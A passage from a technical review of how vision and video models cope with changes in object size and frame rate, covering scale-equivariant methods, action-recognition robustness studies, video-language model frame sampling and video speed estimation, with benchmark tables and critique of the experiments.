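Shrinking the object to 0.7 times its original width lowers the base model's score by 4.9 points, while enlarging it to 1.3 times lowers the score by 1.0. Some of the loss from shrinking may come from the editing. A smaller object exposes a ring of artificially filled background, which a larger object covers. The shrunken object also keeps only about half of its pixels.

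The DEC module makes Swin slightly more accurate but barely less sensitive to object size. It raises accuracy by 0.65 points when objects are shrunk to 0.7 times their normal size, but also by 0.31 points at normal size, so nearly half of the gain is unrelated to shrinking. Accuracy falls by 4.6 points from scale 1.0 to 0.7 with DEC, compared with 4.9 without it. From 1.0 to 1.3, it falls by 1.1 points with DEC and 1.0 without it.

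DEC's gains over augmentation were similar for the other three networks, at 0.21 points for both ViT and DeiT and 0.42 for BEiT, another vision transformer. DEC also improved the four base networks by 0.14 to 0.31 points on unmodified photos, so the added robustness didn't reduce ordinary accuracy.

Augmentation had almost no effect in this experiment, but the experiment was a weak test of it. All the networks were already pretrained on ImageNet, and the extra training lasted only about 2,500 steps of 80 images each. The learning rate started at 0.0000001, which limits how much each step can change the weights. The same researchers used an initial rate a thousand times higher in an object-outlining test. The near-zero effect is therefore not evidence that longer training on resized objects would fail.

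The range is also narrow and was the same in training and testing, so the result measures robustness to familiar changes in size, not scale generalisation. Earlier tests by Li and colleagues on resized animals in ImageNet scenes produced much larger losses because they shrank the animals to 5% of the image.

DEC's lead was wider when both methods had more opportunity to learn. In the outlining test, networks had to mark two computer-rendered objects that moved nearer or farther independently. Averaged over three networks, the overlap with the true outlines was 81.8% with augmentation and 84.2% with DEC. A third version, which was penalized when its outlines didn't scale with the objects, reached 83.0%. This version is the fairest comparison with DEC because both started from the augmented network and trained further. DEC scored 1.2 points higher.

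Rahman and colleagues also tested networks on three-digit numbers whose digits varied independently in size. With only 6,000 training images, average accuracy over six networks was 93.3% with augmentation and 96.7% with DEC. For DINOv2, one of the six, DEC raised accuracy from 95.8% to 97.9%.

This test also included digits enlarged 2 to 3 times, beyond the training set's range of 0.4 to 2 times the original size. On these larger digits, Swin scored 93.8% with augmentation and 96.6% with DEC, which was 2.5 and 1.2 points lower, respectively, than on digits enlarged 1 to 2 times. The random stretching during training may already have produced some digits that large, so this is only modest evidence of generalisation to new sizes, though it is consistent with the results on MNIST Large Scale.

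### What the remedies cost

Augmentation doesn't increase the time a trained network takes to process an image, but it lengthens training or slightly lowers accuracy at each size. On MNIST Large Scale, training the ordinary network on all sizes from 1 to 4 instead of a single size lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points at size 1 and 0.9 points at size 4.

The computation needed for each image grows roughly in proportion to the number of scale channels. The digit experiments suggest spacing the channels by a factor of √2, so each doubling of the scale range requires two more. The apparent size of a car varies sixteenfold between 10 and 160 metres away. Covering that range takes nine channels, plus a few more to maintain accuracy at the ends.

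A network with few parameters can still need a lot of computation and memory. The Gaussian derivative networks are small because all channels share one set of weights, but they process every channel at full resolution. Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained the largest networks that fitted on one processor, whose memory limited them to 17 images per training step on STL-10. STL-10 images are 96 pixels wide, and a standard ImageNet input has 5.4 times as many pixels. Pretraining on ImageNet also usually involves hundreds of images per step. Their variant that filters each map only once needs less computation but is somewhat less accurate.

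DEC takes less computation to run. With DINOv2, it accounted for 0.16 of the 0.66 seconds needed to process 128 images, adding about a third to the running time. It can also be attached to an existing network, whereas steerable filters and Gaussian derivatives replace the network's filters and require training from scratch. For encoders trained on billions of images, that difference may matter more than a few points of accuracy at unusual sizes. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 handle changes in resolution through training at varying resolutions, and both keep ordinary transformer layers.

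## Action recognition at unfamiliar frame rates

An action classifier labels the action in a short video, such as "diving" or "pushing something from left to right". Like an image classifier, it learns from objects of certain sizes in pixels, but it also learns from movements of certain sizes between frames. A new frame rate changes how far objects move from one frame to the next. In published tests, classifiers that received fewer or more widely spaced frames than in training lost from under 1 to over 30 percentage points of accuracy. The loss depends largely on whether a single frame is enough to identify the action.

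### How a classifier samples a clip

Most classifiers process only a sample of a video's frames. Dense sampling takes a fixed number of frames at a fixed temporal stride, such as every fourth frame. Uniform sampling spreads a fixed number of frames evenly over the whole video.

Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, tested six classifiers, including a transformer called MViT that takes 16 frames at a stride of 4. At 30 frames a second, the sampled frames are 0.13 seconds apart and the clip covers 16 × 4 / 30 = 2.1 seconds. If the camera records 10 frames a second, the same settings give frames 0.4 seconds apart and a clip of 6.4 seconds. The network applies the same weights at both rates, although a one-second wave of the hand fills seven or eight sampled frames at 30 frames a second and only two or three at 10.

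In a 3D convolutional network, those weights form filters that span several frames and a patch of the image. For example, a filter three frames long might have a weight of 1 at pixel 0 in the first frame, pixel 1 in the second and pixel 2 in the third, and 0 everywhere else. A bright dot with a value of 1 that moves one pixel per frame gives a response of 3. If the frames are three times as far apart in time, the dot moves three pixels per frame and the response is at most 1. An image filter fails on an enlarged plus sign for the same reason.

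Many video transformers also combine frames in a fixed way. Meta's video encoder V-JEPA 2 cuts a clip into blocks of 2 frames by 16 × 16 pixels and turns each block into one token (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, *V-JEPA 2*, 2025). If it samples every fourth frame, the two frames in a block are 0.13 seconds apart at 30 frames a second and 0.4 seconds apart at 10. TimeSformer, another video transformer, makes each token from a single frame (*Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, 2026).

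V-JEPA 2 encodes each block's position with rotary embedding, the method DINOv3 uses for images, and applies separate rotations for time, height and width. Position in time is measured in blocks rather than seconds, so two neighbouring blocks get the same relative position whether they are 0.27 or 0.8 seconds apart. *PAS* (2025) points out that low frame rates and merged frames also make a transformer more sensitive to the exact frame at which sampling starts.

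Normalisation can add to the mismatch, because the averages stored in a batch normalisation layer depend on how the software sampled the training clips.

### Frame rate, frame count and faster actions

Suppose a hand moves across the image at 150 pixels per second and the camera's exposure is 1/60 of a second. The table shows how different changes affect a 16-frame clip with a stride of 4.

| Change | Frames | Time covered | Hand's movement between sampled frames | Motion blur |
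|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (30 frames a second) | 16 | 2.1 s | 20 px | 2.5 px |
| Camera records 10 frames a second | 16 | 6.4 s | 60 px | 2.5 px |
| Half as many frames, same stride | 8 | 1.1 s | 20 px | 2.5 px |
| Half as many frames, twice the stride | 8 | 2.1 s | 40 px | 2.5 px |
| Hand moves three times as fast | 16 | 2.1 s | 60 px | 7.5 px |

A hand filmed at a third of the usual frame rate moves three times as far between frames, just as it would if it moved three times as fast. The lower frame rate also triples how far everything else that moves in the scene travels between frames, including a dropped ball. When only the hand speeds up, the ball travels its usual distance between frames and the hand is blurrier.

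A developer who knows the camera's frame rate can often compensate by changing the stride. At 10 frames a second, a stride of 1 puts the sampled frames 0.1 seconds apart, close to the 0.13-second gap used in training. At 5 frames a second this no longer works, because even consecutive frames are 0.2 seconds apart. Knowing the frame rate also doesn't help when people move faster, since video files don't record how fast people move.

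With uniform sampling, the camera's frame rate hardly matters as long as the video has enough frames, but the time between sampled frames depends on the video's length. Sixteen sampled frames are 0.25 seconds apart in a 4-second video and 0.63 seconds apart in a 10-second one.

### No single best speed

Ganesh, Hofesmann and colleagues (2018) ran an early systematic test in *T-RECS*. They used HMDB51, which has clips of 51 actions from films and online video, and UCF101, which has 13,320 clips of 101 actions. They changed the speed of each clip by a factor α, so that frame i of the new clip was frame αi of the original, with αi rounded down. With α = 3 the classifier receives every third frame, and with α = 0.2 it receives each frame five times.

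The experiment covered four networks at 15 speeds, with α from 0.2 to 3.0. C3D and I3D use filters that extend over several frames. TSN and a ResNet-50 with a recurrent layer process each frame separately before combining the results. The table gives HMDB51 accuracy at normal speed and the standard deviation of accuracy across the 15 speeds. The last two columns are for networks trained on clips with a random α between 0.2 and 3.0.

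| Network | Accuracy | Spread across speeds | Accuracy, random speeds | Spread, random speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 49.4% | 3.11 | 49.7% | 1.45 |
| I3D | 60.9% | 3.55 | 64.2% | 1.84 |
| TSN | 44.1% | 0.79 | 44.4% | 1.47 |
| ResNet-50, recurrent | 45.4% | 0.64 | 47.4% | 0.61 |

Accuracy varied much less with frame rate for the networks that process frames separately. This isn't necessarily a strength, because a network that ignores motion is automatically insensitive to speed. These networks were also less accurate than I3D, although I3D had the advantage of pretraining on video, while the other two were pretrained only on photos.

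These averages hide large differences between actions. Ganesh and colleagues grouped the speeds into four ranges, and I3D's accuracy differed between its best and worst range by 50 points on "jump" but by only 6.7 on "golf". Speeding up the clips helped the recurrent network recognise hugs but hurt its accuracy on drawing a sword. For TSN, slow clips gave the worst results on drawing a sword and the best on sitting down. The best speed depended on both the action and the network. HMDB51 has about 30 test clips per action, so a 50-point difference is about 15 clips, but many of the smaller differences are only two or three clips and could be due to chance.

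Training on random speeds roughly halved the spread for C3D and I3D and also made I3D more accurate at normal speed. With the team's resampling, I3D's swing on "jump" fell from 50 points to 6.7. However, the networks were tested at the same speeds they were trained on, so the experiment shows that they can learn a wide range of speeds but does not test whether they can generalise beyond it.

The slow clips also differed from real slow motion. At α = 0.2, the picture stays still for five frames and then jumps, whereas a high-speed camera would record smooth movement. This stutter may cause some of the loss at slow speeds.

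### Random gaps between frames

Zhu and Newsam (2018), in *Random Temporal Skipping for Multirate Video Analysis*, varied the speed within each training clip. Their reasoning was that an action such as diving has a slow part and a fast part, so no single stride suits the whole clip. Starting from frame t, the method takes frames

$$v_t,\; v_{t+\tau_1},\; v_{t+\tau_1+\tau_2},\;\ldots$$

and draws each gap τ at random between 0 and a maximum stride. Everything else in training stays the same.

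The method was tested on UCF101 by removing frames from the test videos, either at regular intervals or at random intervals of up to 5 frames. The paper labels the regular intervals 1, 3 and 5, presumably the number of frames skipped, since accuracy already drops at interval 1.

| Test video | Ordinary training | Random gaps in training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Interval 1 | 93.4% | 95.8% |
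| Interval 3 | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Interval 5 | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| Random intervals | 87.0% | 92.3% |

When test frames are spaced at random intervals, the ordinary network loses 8.6 points of accuracy and the one trained on random intervals loses 4.1. The method removes about half the loss and slightly improves accuracy on unchanged video. The gain is largest for actions whose speed varies, at 7.2 points for diving and 6.8 for hammer throw. It is close to zero for playing the guitar, which is recognizable from a single frame, and accuracy on drumming falls by 0.5 points.

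Zhu and Newsam attribute the remaining shortfall to the short videos in UCF101, which provide few training clips with large gaps between frames. The method also draws each gap separately, which may contribute. In a clip with 10 gaps, each from 0 to 5, the chance that all of them equal 5 is one in 60 million. Large and small gaps nearly always average out, so the network trains on many clips with uneven speeds but almost none that are fast throughout. Ganesh and colleagues avoided this by drawing one factor for the whole clip.

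On ActivityNet, a collection of videos that mostly last 5 to 10 minutes, accuracy rose as the maximum stride between sampled frames increased to about 6 frames, then levelled off. Zhu and Newsam suspect that convolutional networks can't relate frames that are farther apart.

### Actions that need motion

Both of these studies used datasets in which the background often reveals the action, such as a pool in a diving video. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared a dataset of this kind, Mini Kinetics, with one in which recognition depends more on motion, Mini SSV2. Mini Kinetics contains 200 kinds of action. Mini SSV2 contains 87 kinds of simple action with everyday objects, and a still frame is often not enough to tell them apart. They trained eight networks on unchanged video and lowered the frame rate of the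 test videos by five different amounts. The table gives average accuracy for four of the networks.

| Network | Mini Kinetics | Lower frame rate | Mini SSV2 | Lower frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 70.5% | 68.9% | 58.5% | 49.0% |
| SlowFast | 69.2% | 68.5% | 48.7% | 37.1% |
| TAM | 66.9% | 65.0% | 61.8% | 49.9% |
| TimeSformer | 82.2% | 81.1% | 60.5% | 57.1% |

All eight networks lost less than 2 points on Mini Kinetics. On Mini SSV2, the seven convolutional networks lost 9.5 to 11.9 points and TimeSformer lost 3.4. TimeSformer's single-frame tokens may explain its smaller loss, but so may its size, since it has almost three times as many parameters as the next largest network. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

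Video length may account for part of the difference between the datasets. Yi and colleagues sampled 32 frames uniformly from each video, so a lower frame rate matters most when it leaves a video with fewer than 32. At 5 frames a second, a 4-second video has only 20. Mini SSV2 videos last 3 to 5 seconds and Mini Kinetics videos 6 to 10, so Mini SSV2 videos fall below 32 frames first as the frame rate drops.

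Training on video with a lowered frame rate made little difference in a small follow-up. A 3D ResNet-18 trained this way on 40 Kinetics actions scored 77.2% on low-frame-rate video, compared with 76.8% after ordinary training. But the ordinary network lost only 2.1 points when the frame rate was lowered, so there was little accuracy to recover. A dataset like Mini SSV2 would have been a better test.

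Schiappa and colleagues found the same contrast between datasets when they changed the sampling rate, froze frames, and shuffled or reversed the video. SlowFast kept 93% of its accuracy on Kinetics and 48% on the full Something-Something V2 dataset. The second figure is misleadingly low, because a reversed video of "pushing something from left to right" shows a movement from right to left, but the test counts "right to left" as wrong.

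Losses can be larger when a model has to find where an action starts and ends in a long video. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Temporal Action Detection Models Against Temporal Corruptions* (2024) reports that the average precision of a detector called TemporalMaxer fell from 60.7 on unchanged video to 40.1 at a different frame rate, 45.3 in time-lapse and 56.0 in slow motion. *End-to-End Action Segmentation Transformer* (2025) reports that leading models for dividing long videos into actions typically struggle at low frame rates.

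### Temporal frequency deviation

In *Frame Flexible Network*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network for each number of frames, to separate the effect of missing information from the effect of a mismatch with training. Touvron and colleagues had done the same for each image size. Zhang, Bai and colleagues sampled frames uniformly, so fewer frames are also further apart. For example, four frames from a 4-second video are one second apart.

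Zhang and colleagues mainly tested TSM, an image network that passes some of its features between neighbouring frames. After training with 16 frames on Something-Something V1, it scored 48.6% when tested with 16 frames and 20.6% with 4. A copy trained and tested with 4 frames scored 39.7%. About 19 of the 28 lost points therefore come from the mismatch between training and test frame counts, which Zhang and colleagues call temporal frequency deviation. Missing information explains at most the other 9.

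The effect depends heavily on the dataset, even with the same network and the same numbers of frames. With 4 frames, the mismatch lowered accuracy by 21.9 points on Something-Something V2 but by 2.2 on Kinetics. This supports the idea that motion matters more than video length in Yi and colleagues' results. The effect also occurs in transformers. Uniformer, which combines convolution and attention, fell from 56.7% with 16 frames to 22.4% with 4, while a separately trained copy scored 44.3% with 4 frames.

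Zhang and colleagues suspect that normalisation is one cause. When a network trained with 16 frames receives a 4-frame clip, a batch normalisation layer computes

$$y = \gamma_{16}\,\frac{x_4 - \mu_{16}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{16}^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_{16}$$

where x₄ is a value from the 4-frame clip, μ₁₆ and σ₁₆² are the mean and variance from 16-frame training, γ₁₆ and β₁₆ are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant. They compared networks trained with 4 and 16 frames and found that the means and variances differed. That alone doesn't show how much of the loss normalisation causes. A more direct test would be to recompute the means and variances on 4-frame clips and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

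Their remedy, the Frame Flexible Network (FFN), resembles the network that Wang, Sun and colleagues trained at several image resolutions. Each training step works like this:

1. Sample the same video at 4, 8 and 16 frames.
2. Run all three clips through one network with shared filters and a shared classifier. Each frame count has its own normalisation and its own small extra filters, which adjust the output of the shared ones.
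3. Train the 16-frame prediction to match the correct label.
4. Train the 4-frame and 8-frame predictions to match the 16-frame prediction.

The total error to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{16}(y) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{16}\,\|\,p_8) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{16}\,\|\,p_4)$$

where y is here the correct label, p₁₆, p₈ and p₄ are the predicted probabilities, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. At test time, the software uses the normalisation and extra filters for the nearest trained frame count, or the higher one if two are equally near.

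The table gives TSM's accuracy on Something-Something V1.

| Training | 4 frames | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 frames only | 20.6% | 30.2% | 37.4% | 42.7% | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| Separate network for each count | 39.7% | 43.7% | 45.6% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 48.6% |
| FFN with 4 and 16 | 41.7% | 42.1% | 37.9% | 46.1% | 48.1% | 49.8% |
| FFN with 4, 8 and 16 | 42.9% | 46.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% | 48.9% | 50.8% |

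With three frame counts, a single FFN is more accurate than the separately trained networks at each one. Without separate normalisation, its accuracy falls from 42.9% to 35.8% with 4 frames and from 50.8% to 44.6% with 16. Simpler training methods involved a trade-off. When each training step used either 4 or 16 frames at random, accuracy with 4 frames rose to 37.6%, but accuracy with 16 fell to 45.4%. FFN avoids this trade-off but processes 28 frames per video in training instead of 16.

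FFN trained with 4 and 16 frames scores only 37.9% when tested with 8, a count between the two. This is hardly better than the network trained only with 16 frames and almost 8 points below a network trained with 8. Adding 8-frame clips to the training solves the problem, so FFN seems to work by training on closely spaced frame counts rather than by learning how motion changes with frame spacing. FFN trained with three counts also beat separately trained networks at 2, 18 and 20 frames, but these counts are only slightly outside its training range.

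### Networks with two frame rates

SlowFast uses two frame rates, so it might seem well suited to changes in frame rate. It feeds a few widely spaced frames into one network and many closely spaced frames into another, with connections between them. The slow network is meant to capture what is in the scene, and the fast network how it moves. *DejaVid* (2025) explains that MTV extends this idea to several frame rates and image resolutions.

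SlowFast processes video at two frame rates, but this didn't make it robust to unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues trained it with 64 frames in the fast pathway and tested it with 16, and its accuracy fell from 45.9% to 15.1%. A copy trained with 16 frames scored 39.9%. SlowFast's drop of 30.8 points was slightly larger than TSM's drop of 28 for the same fourfold reduction. Yi and colleagues also found that SlowFast's drop on Mini SSV2 was among the largest in their tests.

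This happens because SlowFast's fast and slow parts have different weights. If the fast part normally receives frames 0.07 seconds apart and the slow part 0.28 seconds apart, running the camera at a quarter of its usual frame rate changes the intervals to 0.28 and 1.12 seconds. The fast part then receives frames at the spacing that the slow part was trained on, but can't use what the slow part learned. Scale channels avoid this problem by sharing weights. FFN does improve SlowFast, to 43.9% with 16 frames and 47.3% with 64.

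### Current video encoders

Most of these results are for networks trained on one labelled dataset. Current encoders such as V-JEPA 2, VideoPrism and InternVideo first learn from much larger collections. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a million hours of video, which must include actions at many speeds. A small classifier, called a probe, then learns to recognise actions from the encoder's output while the encoder stays fixed.

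No published test seems to measure how accurately these encoders recognise actions at frame rates outside their training. Assran and colleagues lengthened V-JEPA 2's clips from 16 to 64 frames late in training, and average accuracy on six tasks improved. But they raised the image resolution at the same time and trained the encoder on the longer clips, so the result is only weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar frame rates.

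The closest robustness study is *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026). It compares V-JEPA 2, its successor V-JEPA 2.1, VideoPrism and VideoMAEv2 on Something-Something V2, using the same kind of probe for each. V-JEPA 2.1 was the most accurate at every level of damage, averaged over motion blur and five other image distortions. It also did best when the researchers froze a block of frames. That test resembles a camera stalling for a moment, whereas a slower camera changes the spacing of every frame.

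Their results also show why a frame-rate test should measure accuracy, not just how much an encoder's output changes. When they deleted random blocks of video, VideoPrism's output stayed over 98% similar to the original, but its accuracy dropped to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's output changed more, yet it kept 46.1% accuracy.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that shuffling the frames lowered the scores of five V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders on a test of physical understanding by 14 to 34 points, even with the most capable of three kinds of probe. This shows that the encoders depend on the order of frames, but not whether they are sensitive to the time between frames.

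Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, tested frame spacing more directly, though not its effect on action recognition. They took 1,200 clips from Something-Something V2, made a half-speed version of each, and trained a linear probe on each encoder's output to tell the two speeds apart. Guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 81.2% and 84.7% with two sizes of V-JEPA 2.1, 76.8% with VideoMAE and 70.3% with ViCLIP, which learns to match video with text. It scored 73.5% even with SigLIP, which encodes each frame separately, because the probe could compare the frames.

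The output of all these encoders therefore changes with speed. Kim and colleagues found that in V-JEPA 2.1 this change overlaps considerably with the differences between one video's content and another's. Reversing or mirroring a clip caused changes with much less overlap. An action classifier could ignore the effect of speed if it were confined to a separate part of the output, but because of the overlap, a classifier trained at one speed might mistake a change of speed for a change of action. Researchers could check this by training a probe at one frame rate, testing it at several others, and comparing it with probes trained at each of those rates.

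## Frame rate and playback speed in video-language models and generators

A vision-language model can answer questions about hours-long videos, but it usually receives only a few frames per second. At a low frame rate, it may miss the event it is asked about. A higher frame rate takes more computation and doesn't always improve the answers. Video generators often produce motion that is too slow for the file's frame rate.

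### From frames to tokens

Alibaba's Qwen team explains how one vision-language model processes video in *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025):

1. Software samples frames from the video, for example two per second, and resizes them so that their height and width are multiples of 28 pixels.
2. The vision encoder groups the frames in pairs and cuts each pair into blocks of 14 × 14 pixels.
3. A small network merges every four neighbouring blocks into one token.
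4. The language model receives the tokens together with the question and writes an answer.

Each token covers 28 × 28 pixels in two frames. If the frames are 448 × 252 pixels, each pair produces 16 × 9 = 144 tokens. A 10-second video produces 1,440 tokens at 2 frames per second and 21,600 at 30. *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) points out that most models sample only a few frames per second and discard the rest.

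At 2 frames a second, a hand that crosses the image at 150 pixels per second jumps 75 pixels between frames. A brief event can also fall between two frames. If it lasts d seconds and the frames are Δ seconds apart, with d shorter than Δ, the chance that a frame captures it is d/Δ. A 0.2-second event has a 40% chance at 2 frames a second and a 20% chance at 1.

### More frames or more detail

The token limit creates a trade-off between frame rate and resolution. In most of the tests in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model received 2 frames a second, with at most 2,048 frames, 640 tokens per frame and 224,000 tokens in total. At 640 tokens per frame, the model reaches the total limit after about 350 frames, or three minutes of video. If it uses all 2,048 frames, each one gets about 109 tokens, and objects are less than half as wide in pixels. Even then, the frames of a two-hour film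 are 3.5 seconds apart. In a long video, objects can therefore appear smaller and move further between frames.

The best sampling rate depends on the question. Qu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Your Vision-Language Model Get Lost in the Long Video Sampling Dilemma?*, give the example of a video from a body-worn camera. One frame a minute is often enough to list the places the wearer visited, but working out the order in which they packed their shopping requires dense sampling.

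Different frame limits also complicate comparisons between models. The Qwen team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 512 frames, GPT-5 256 and Claude Opus 4.1 100, because of limits on resources and the companies' interfaces. Spread evenly over a 10-minute video, those frames would be 1.2, 2.3 and 6 seconds apart. *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (2025) found that the ranking of small vision-language models changed when they all received the same frames. Beyond 256 frames, accuracy levelled off or fell slightly.

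### Telling the model when each frame was taken

Qwen2-VL numbered video frames 0, 1, 2 and so on regardless of the time between them, so its position codes carried no information about the spacing. The later Qwen2.5-VL ties the numbers to real time and was also trained at varying frame rates. Qwen3-Omni, a related model that also processes sound, advances the number by one every 80 milliseconds, according to *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). Neighbouring frames therefore differ by 5 when a video is sampled every 0.4 seconds and by 10 when it is sampled every 0.8 seconds.

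The team later dropped this method in Qwen3-VL because it produced very large, widely spaced numbers for long videos, which made those videos harder for the model to understand. The method also needed training videos sampled evenly across many frame rates, which were expensive to prepare. Qwen3-VL instead receives the time as text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames, which takes a few more tokens. *TimeLens* (2025) compares time-based position codes and text labels with a third option, a single sentence before the video that lists the times of all the frames.

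Time codes can't restore movement that happened between the frames. In Qwen2.5-VL, only the language model receives the time codes, after the encoder has merged each pair of frames without information about their spacing. The temporal frequency deviation that Zhang and colleagues found could therefore still arise in the encoder.

### The same questions at different frame rates

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 questions about brief events, such as a ball changing direction. Of the 609 events timed, 87.7% lasted a second or less. The best model, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly. A multiple-choice answer counts only if the model picks the right option in every shuffled order, so random guessing would succeed on one in 256 four-option questions.

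Raising the frame rate helped some models up to a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% at 1 frame a second, 38.3% at 5, 36.3% at 8 and 36.6% at 16, while the Qwen3.5 models gained little. Open-weight models correctly answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of the questions for which reviewers found enough evidence in the frames sampled at 8 per second. Missing frames therefore explain only part of the errors.

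*Time Blindness* (2025) uses videos whose content is visible only through changes over time. Three people identified more than 95% of them at 20 to 30 frames a second, 59.4% at 10 and none at 1. Four models, including GPT-4o, scored zero at every frame rate. Training on 1,100 similar videos didn't help, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main cause of their failure.

Video-language models also did poorly at identifying the direction of camera movement. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on controlled camera movements. They scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, where guessing would give 16.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate. People answered correctly 98% of the time.

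### Frame rate when a model judges generated videos

Developers also use vision-language models to score generated videos, so the frame rate at which the judging model receives them can affect a generator's score. In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave generators a starting image and an instruction, for example to show what happens when a hand flicks away a sheet of paper. Qwen3.5-27B then answered questions about each video, and a second step compared its answers with the expected ones. The table shows the percentage of matching answers when Qwen3.5-27B received the same videos at three frame rates.

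| Generator | 2 frames a second | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 37.8% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| Sora 2, 8-second videos | 34.4% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
| Sora 2, 12-second videos | 36.3% | 35.2% | 36.9% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 34.8% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
| Kling | 34.0% | 36.3% | 35.3% |
| Wan 2.6 | 31.9% | 35.8% | 33.7% |
| Average | 34.9% | 37.2% | 37.6% |

The average rose from 34.9% to 37.2% because the judge's answers changed, while the generators' videos stayed the same. The low scores are harder to interpret, since a wrong answer can mean either that the video shows the wrong outcome or that the judge missed the right one.

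Frame rate can also change the ranking. The 12-second Sora 2 videos come second at 2 frames a second and last at 4. The 8-second Sora 2 videos overtake Seedance 2.0 at 8 frames a second. These differences are only a few points, so some may be due to chance. The gap between commercial and open generators is much larger than the effect of frame rate. Five open generators scored 17.5% to 22.1% at 4 frames a second.

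Wu and colleagues chose 4 frames a second as the best compromise. A five-second video takes about 4,500 tokens at 2 frames a second, 9,000 at 4 and 12,200 at 8. Going from 4 to 8 doubles the number of frames but adds only about a third more tokens, so each frame presumably carries less detail. This may be one reason the average barely improves.

Sampling a fixed number of frames from each video creates a different bias. In a separate test, a model compared pairs of videos using 8 frames from each, which are 0.6 seconds apart in a 5-second video and 1.5 seconds apart in a 12-second one. The model ranked the two sets of Sora 2 videos first and second, while people ranked them fifth and sixth. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to longer videos showing more events in the same number of frames. The model was also unreliable when people had rated two videos almost equally.

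### Estimating the speed of a video

Training can teach a vision-language model to answer questions about speed. Kim and colleagues trained V-JEPA-LM partly on altered videos. Some showed the same clip at two speeds, some sped up or slowed down halfway through, and others were in slow motion or time-lapse. Altered videos of all kinds made up 6% of the training examples and raised scores on speed questions from other benchmarks by 38.1 points.

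The model may have learned a fairly simple cue, the average difference between consecutive frames. When Kim and colleagues checked 300 training examples of each of two types, this difference identified the faster clip every time and the correct change of speed at least 95% of the time. The cue works when the same clip appears at two speeds, but it can't by itself distinguish a slow walk from a run in slow motion.

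Two 2026 studies estimate a video's speed as a number. *The Pulse of Motion* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) predicts the physical frame rate, the number of frames per second of real time. A video recorded at 240 frames per second and played at 30 has a physical frame rate of 240 and shows motion at one-eighth of real speed.

They started with videos whose frame rates they could verify and used software to add frames until each had 240 per second. From these they made 465,535 clips at 18 frame rates, ranging from 2 to 240 frames per second. For 30 frames per second, for example, they kept every eighth frame for a sharp version or averaged 2, 4 or 8 consecutive frames to imitate motion blur. They also imitated a rolling shutter, which records different parts of a frame at slightly different times.

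On real videos from separate sources, the version for common frame rates (12 to 60 frames a second) had an average error of 3.46 frames a second, or 9%. Varying the simulated camera in training made the estimates more robust, as the average error was 5.12 frames a second without blur and rolling shutter.

Gao and colleagues report much larger errors for general-purpose vision-language models, such as 21.67 frames a second for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is doubtful because these models were probably tested on different clips than the specialised predictor was. In 11 of the 12 results for these models, the average prediction and the average error add up to exactly 50. This would happen if every clip had a true rate of 50 and the models' predictions were always too low, yet the average true rate in the test set is 38.81.

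Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Fast and Slow*, trained a network on videos whose speed they mostly didn't know. If V is a video, Vᵏ is the same video sped up k times, and f is the estimated speed, where 1 is normal, then f(Vᵏ) should equal k times f(V). Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \big[\log f(V^k) - \log\big(k\,f(V)\big)\big]^2$$

This makes the estimate equivariant to changes in speed, but it doesn't establish which speed is normal. If every estimate doubled, the two logarithms would grow by the same amount and the error wouldn't change. The researchers therefore added a small set of videos with known speeds.

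They tested the network on 111 online videos whose titles or descriptions gave the speed. The last column shows the typical factor by which the network's speed estimates were wrong.

| Method | Correlation with true speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.880 | 1.64 times |
| Wu, Luo and colleagues | 0.735 | 1.91 times |
| Gao and colleagues | 0.508 | 3.26 times |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.426 | 4.80 times |

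An error of 1.91 times is still large. It means estimating fourfold slow motion as about twofold or eightfold. The predictor from *The Pulse of Motion* did far worse here than in that paper's own test. Wu, Luo and colleagues attribute this to the predictor's training data, which included few videos recorded above 60 frames a second. If so, the predictor generalises poorly to unfamiliar speeds.

Their own network depends heavily on repeating the estimate. If it first estimates that a video is in tenfold slow motion, software speeds the video up ten times and the network estimates the remaining difference. This form of canonicalisation brings an unfamiliar speed closer to those that are common in training. Three rounds reduced the typical error from a factor of 2.50 to 1.91, and from 3.43 to 2.09 for a version trained without the team's slow-motion collection.

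The researchers also trained a detector to find the moment when a video changes speed. Speeding up a recording raises the pitch of its sound, so they used changes in pitch to label over 8,000 examples automatically. The detector, which receives only the images, was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a method that measures movement between frames and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5. The test included only examples where human reviewers agreed with the label from the sound, which may have removed the hardest cases.

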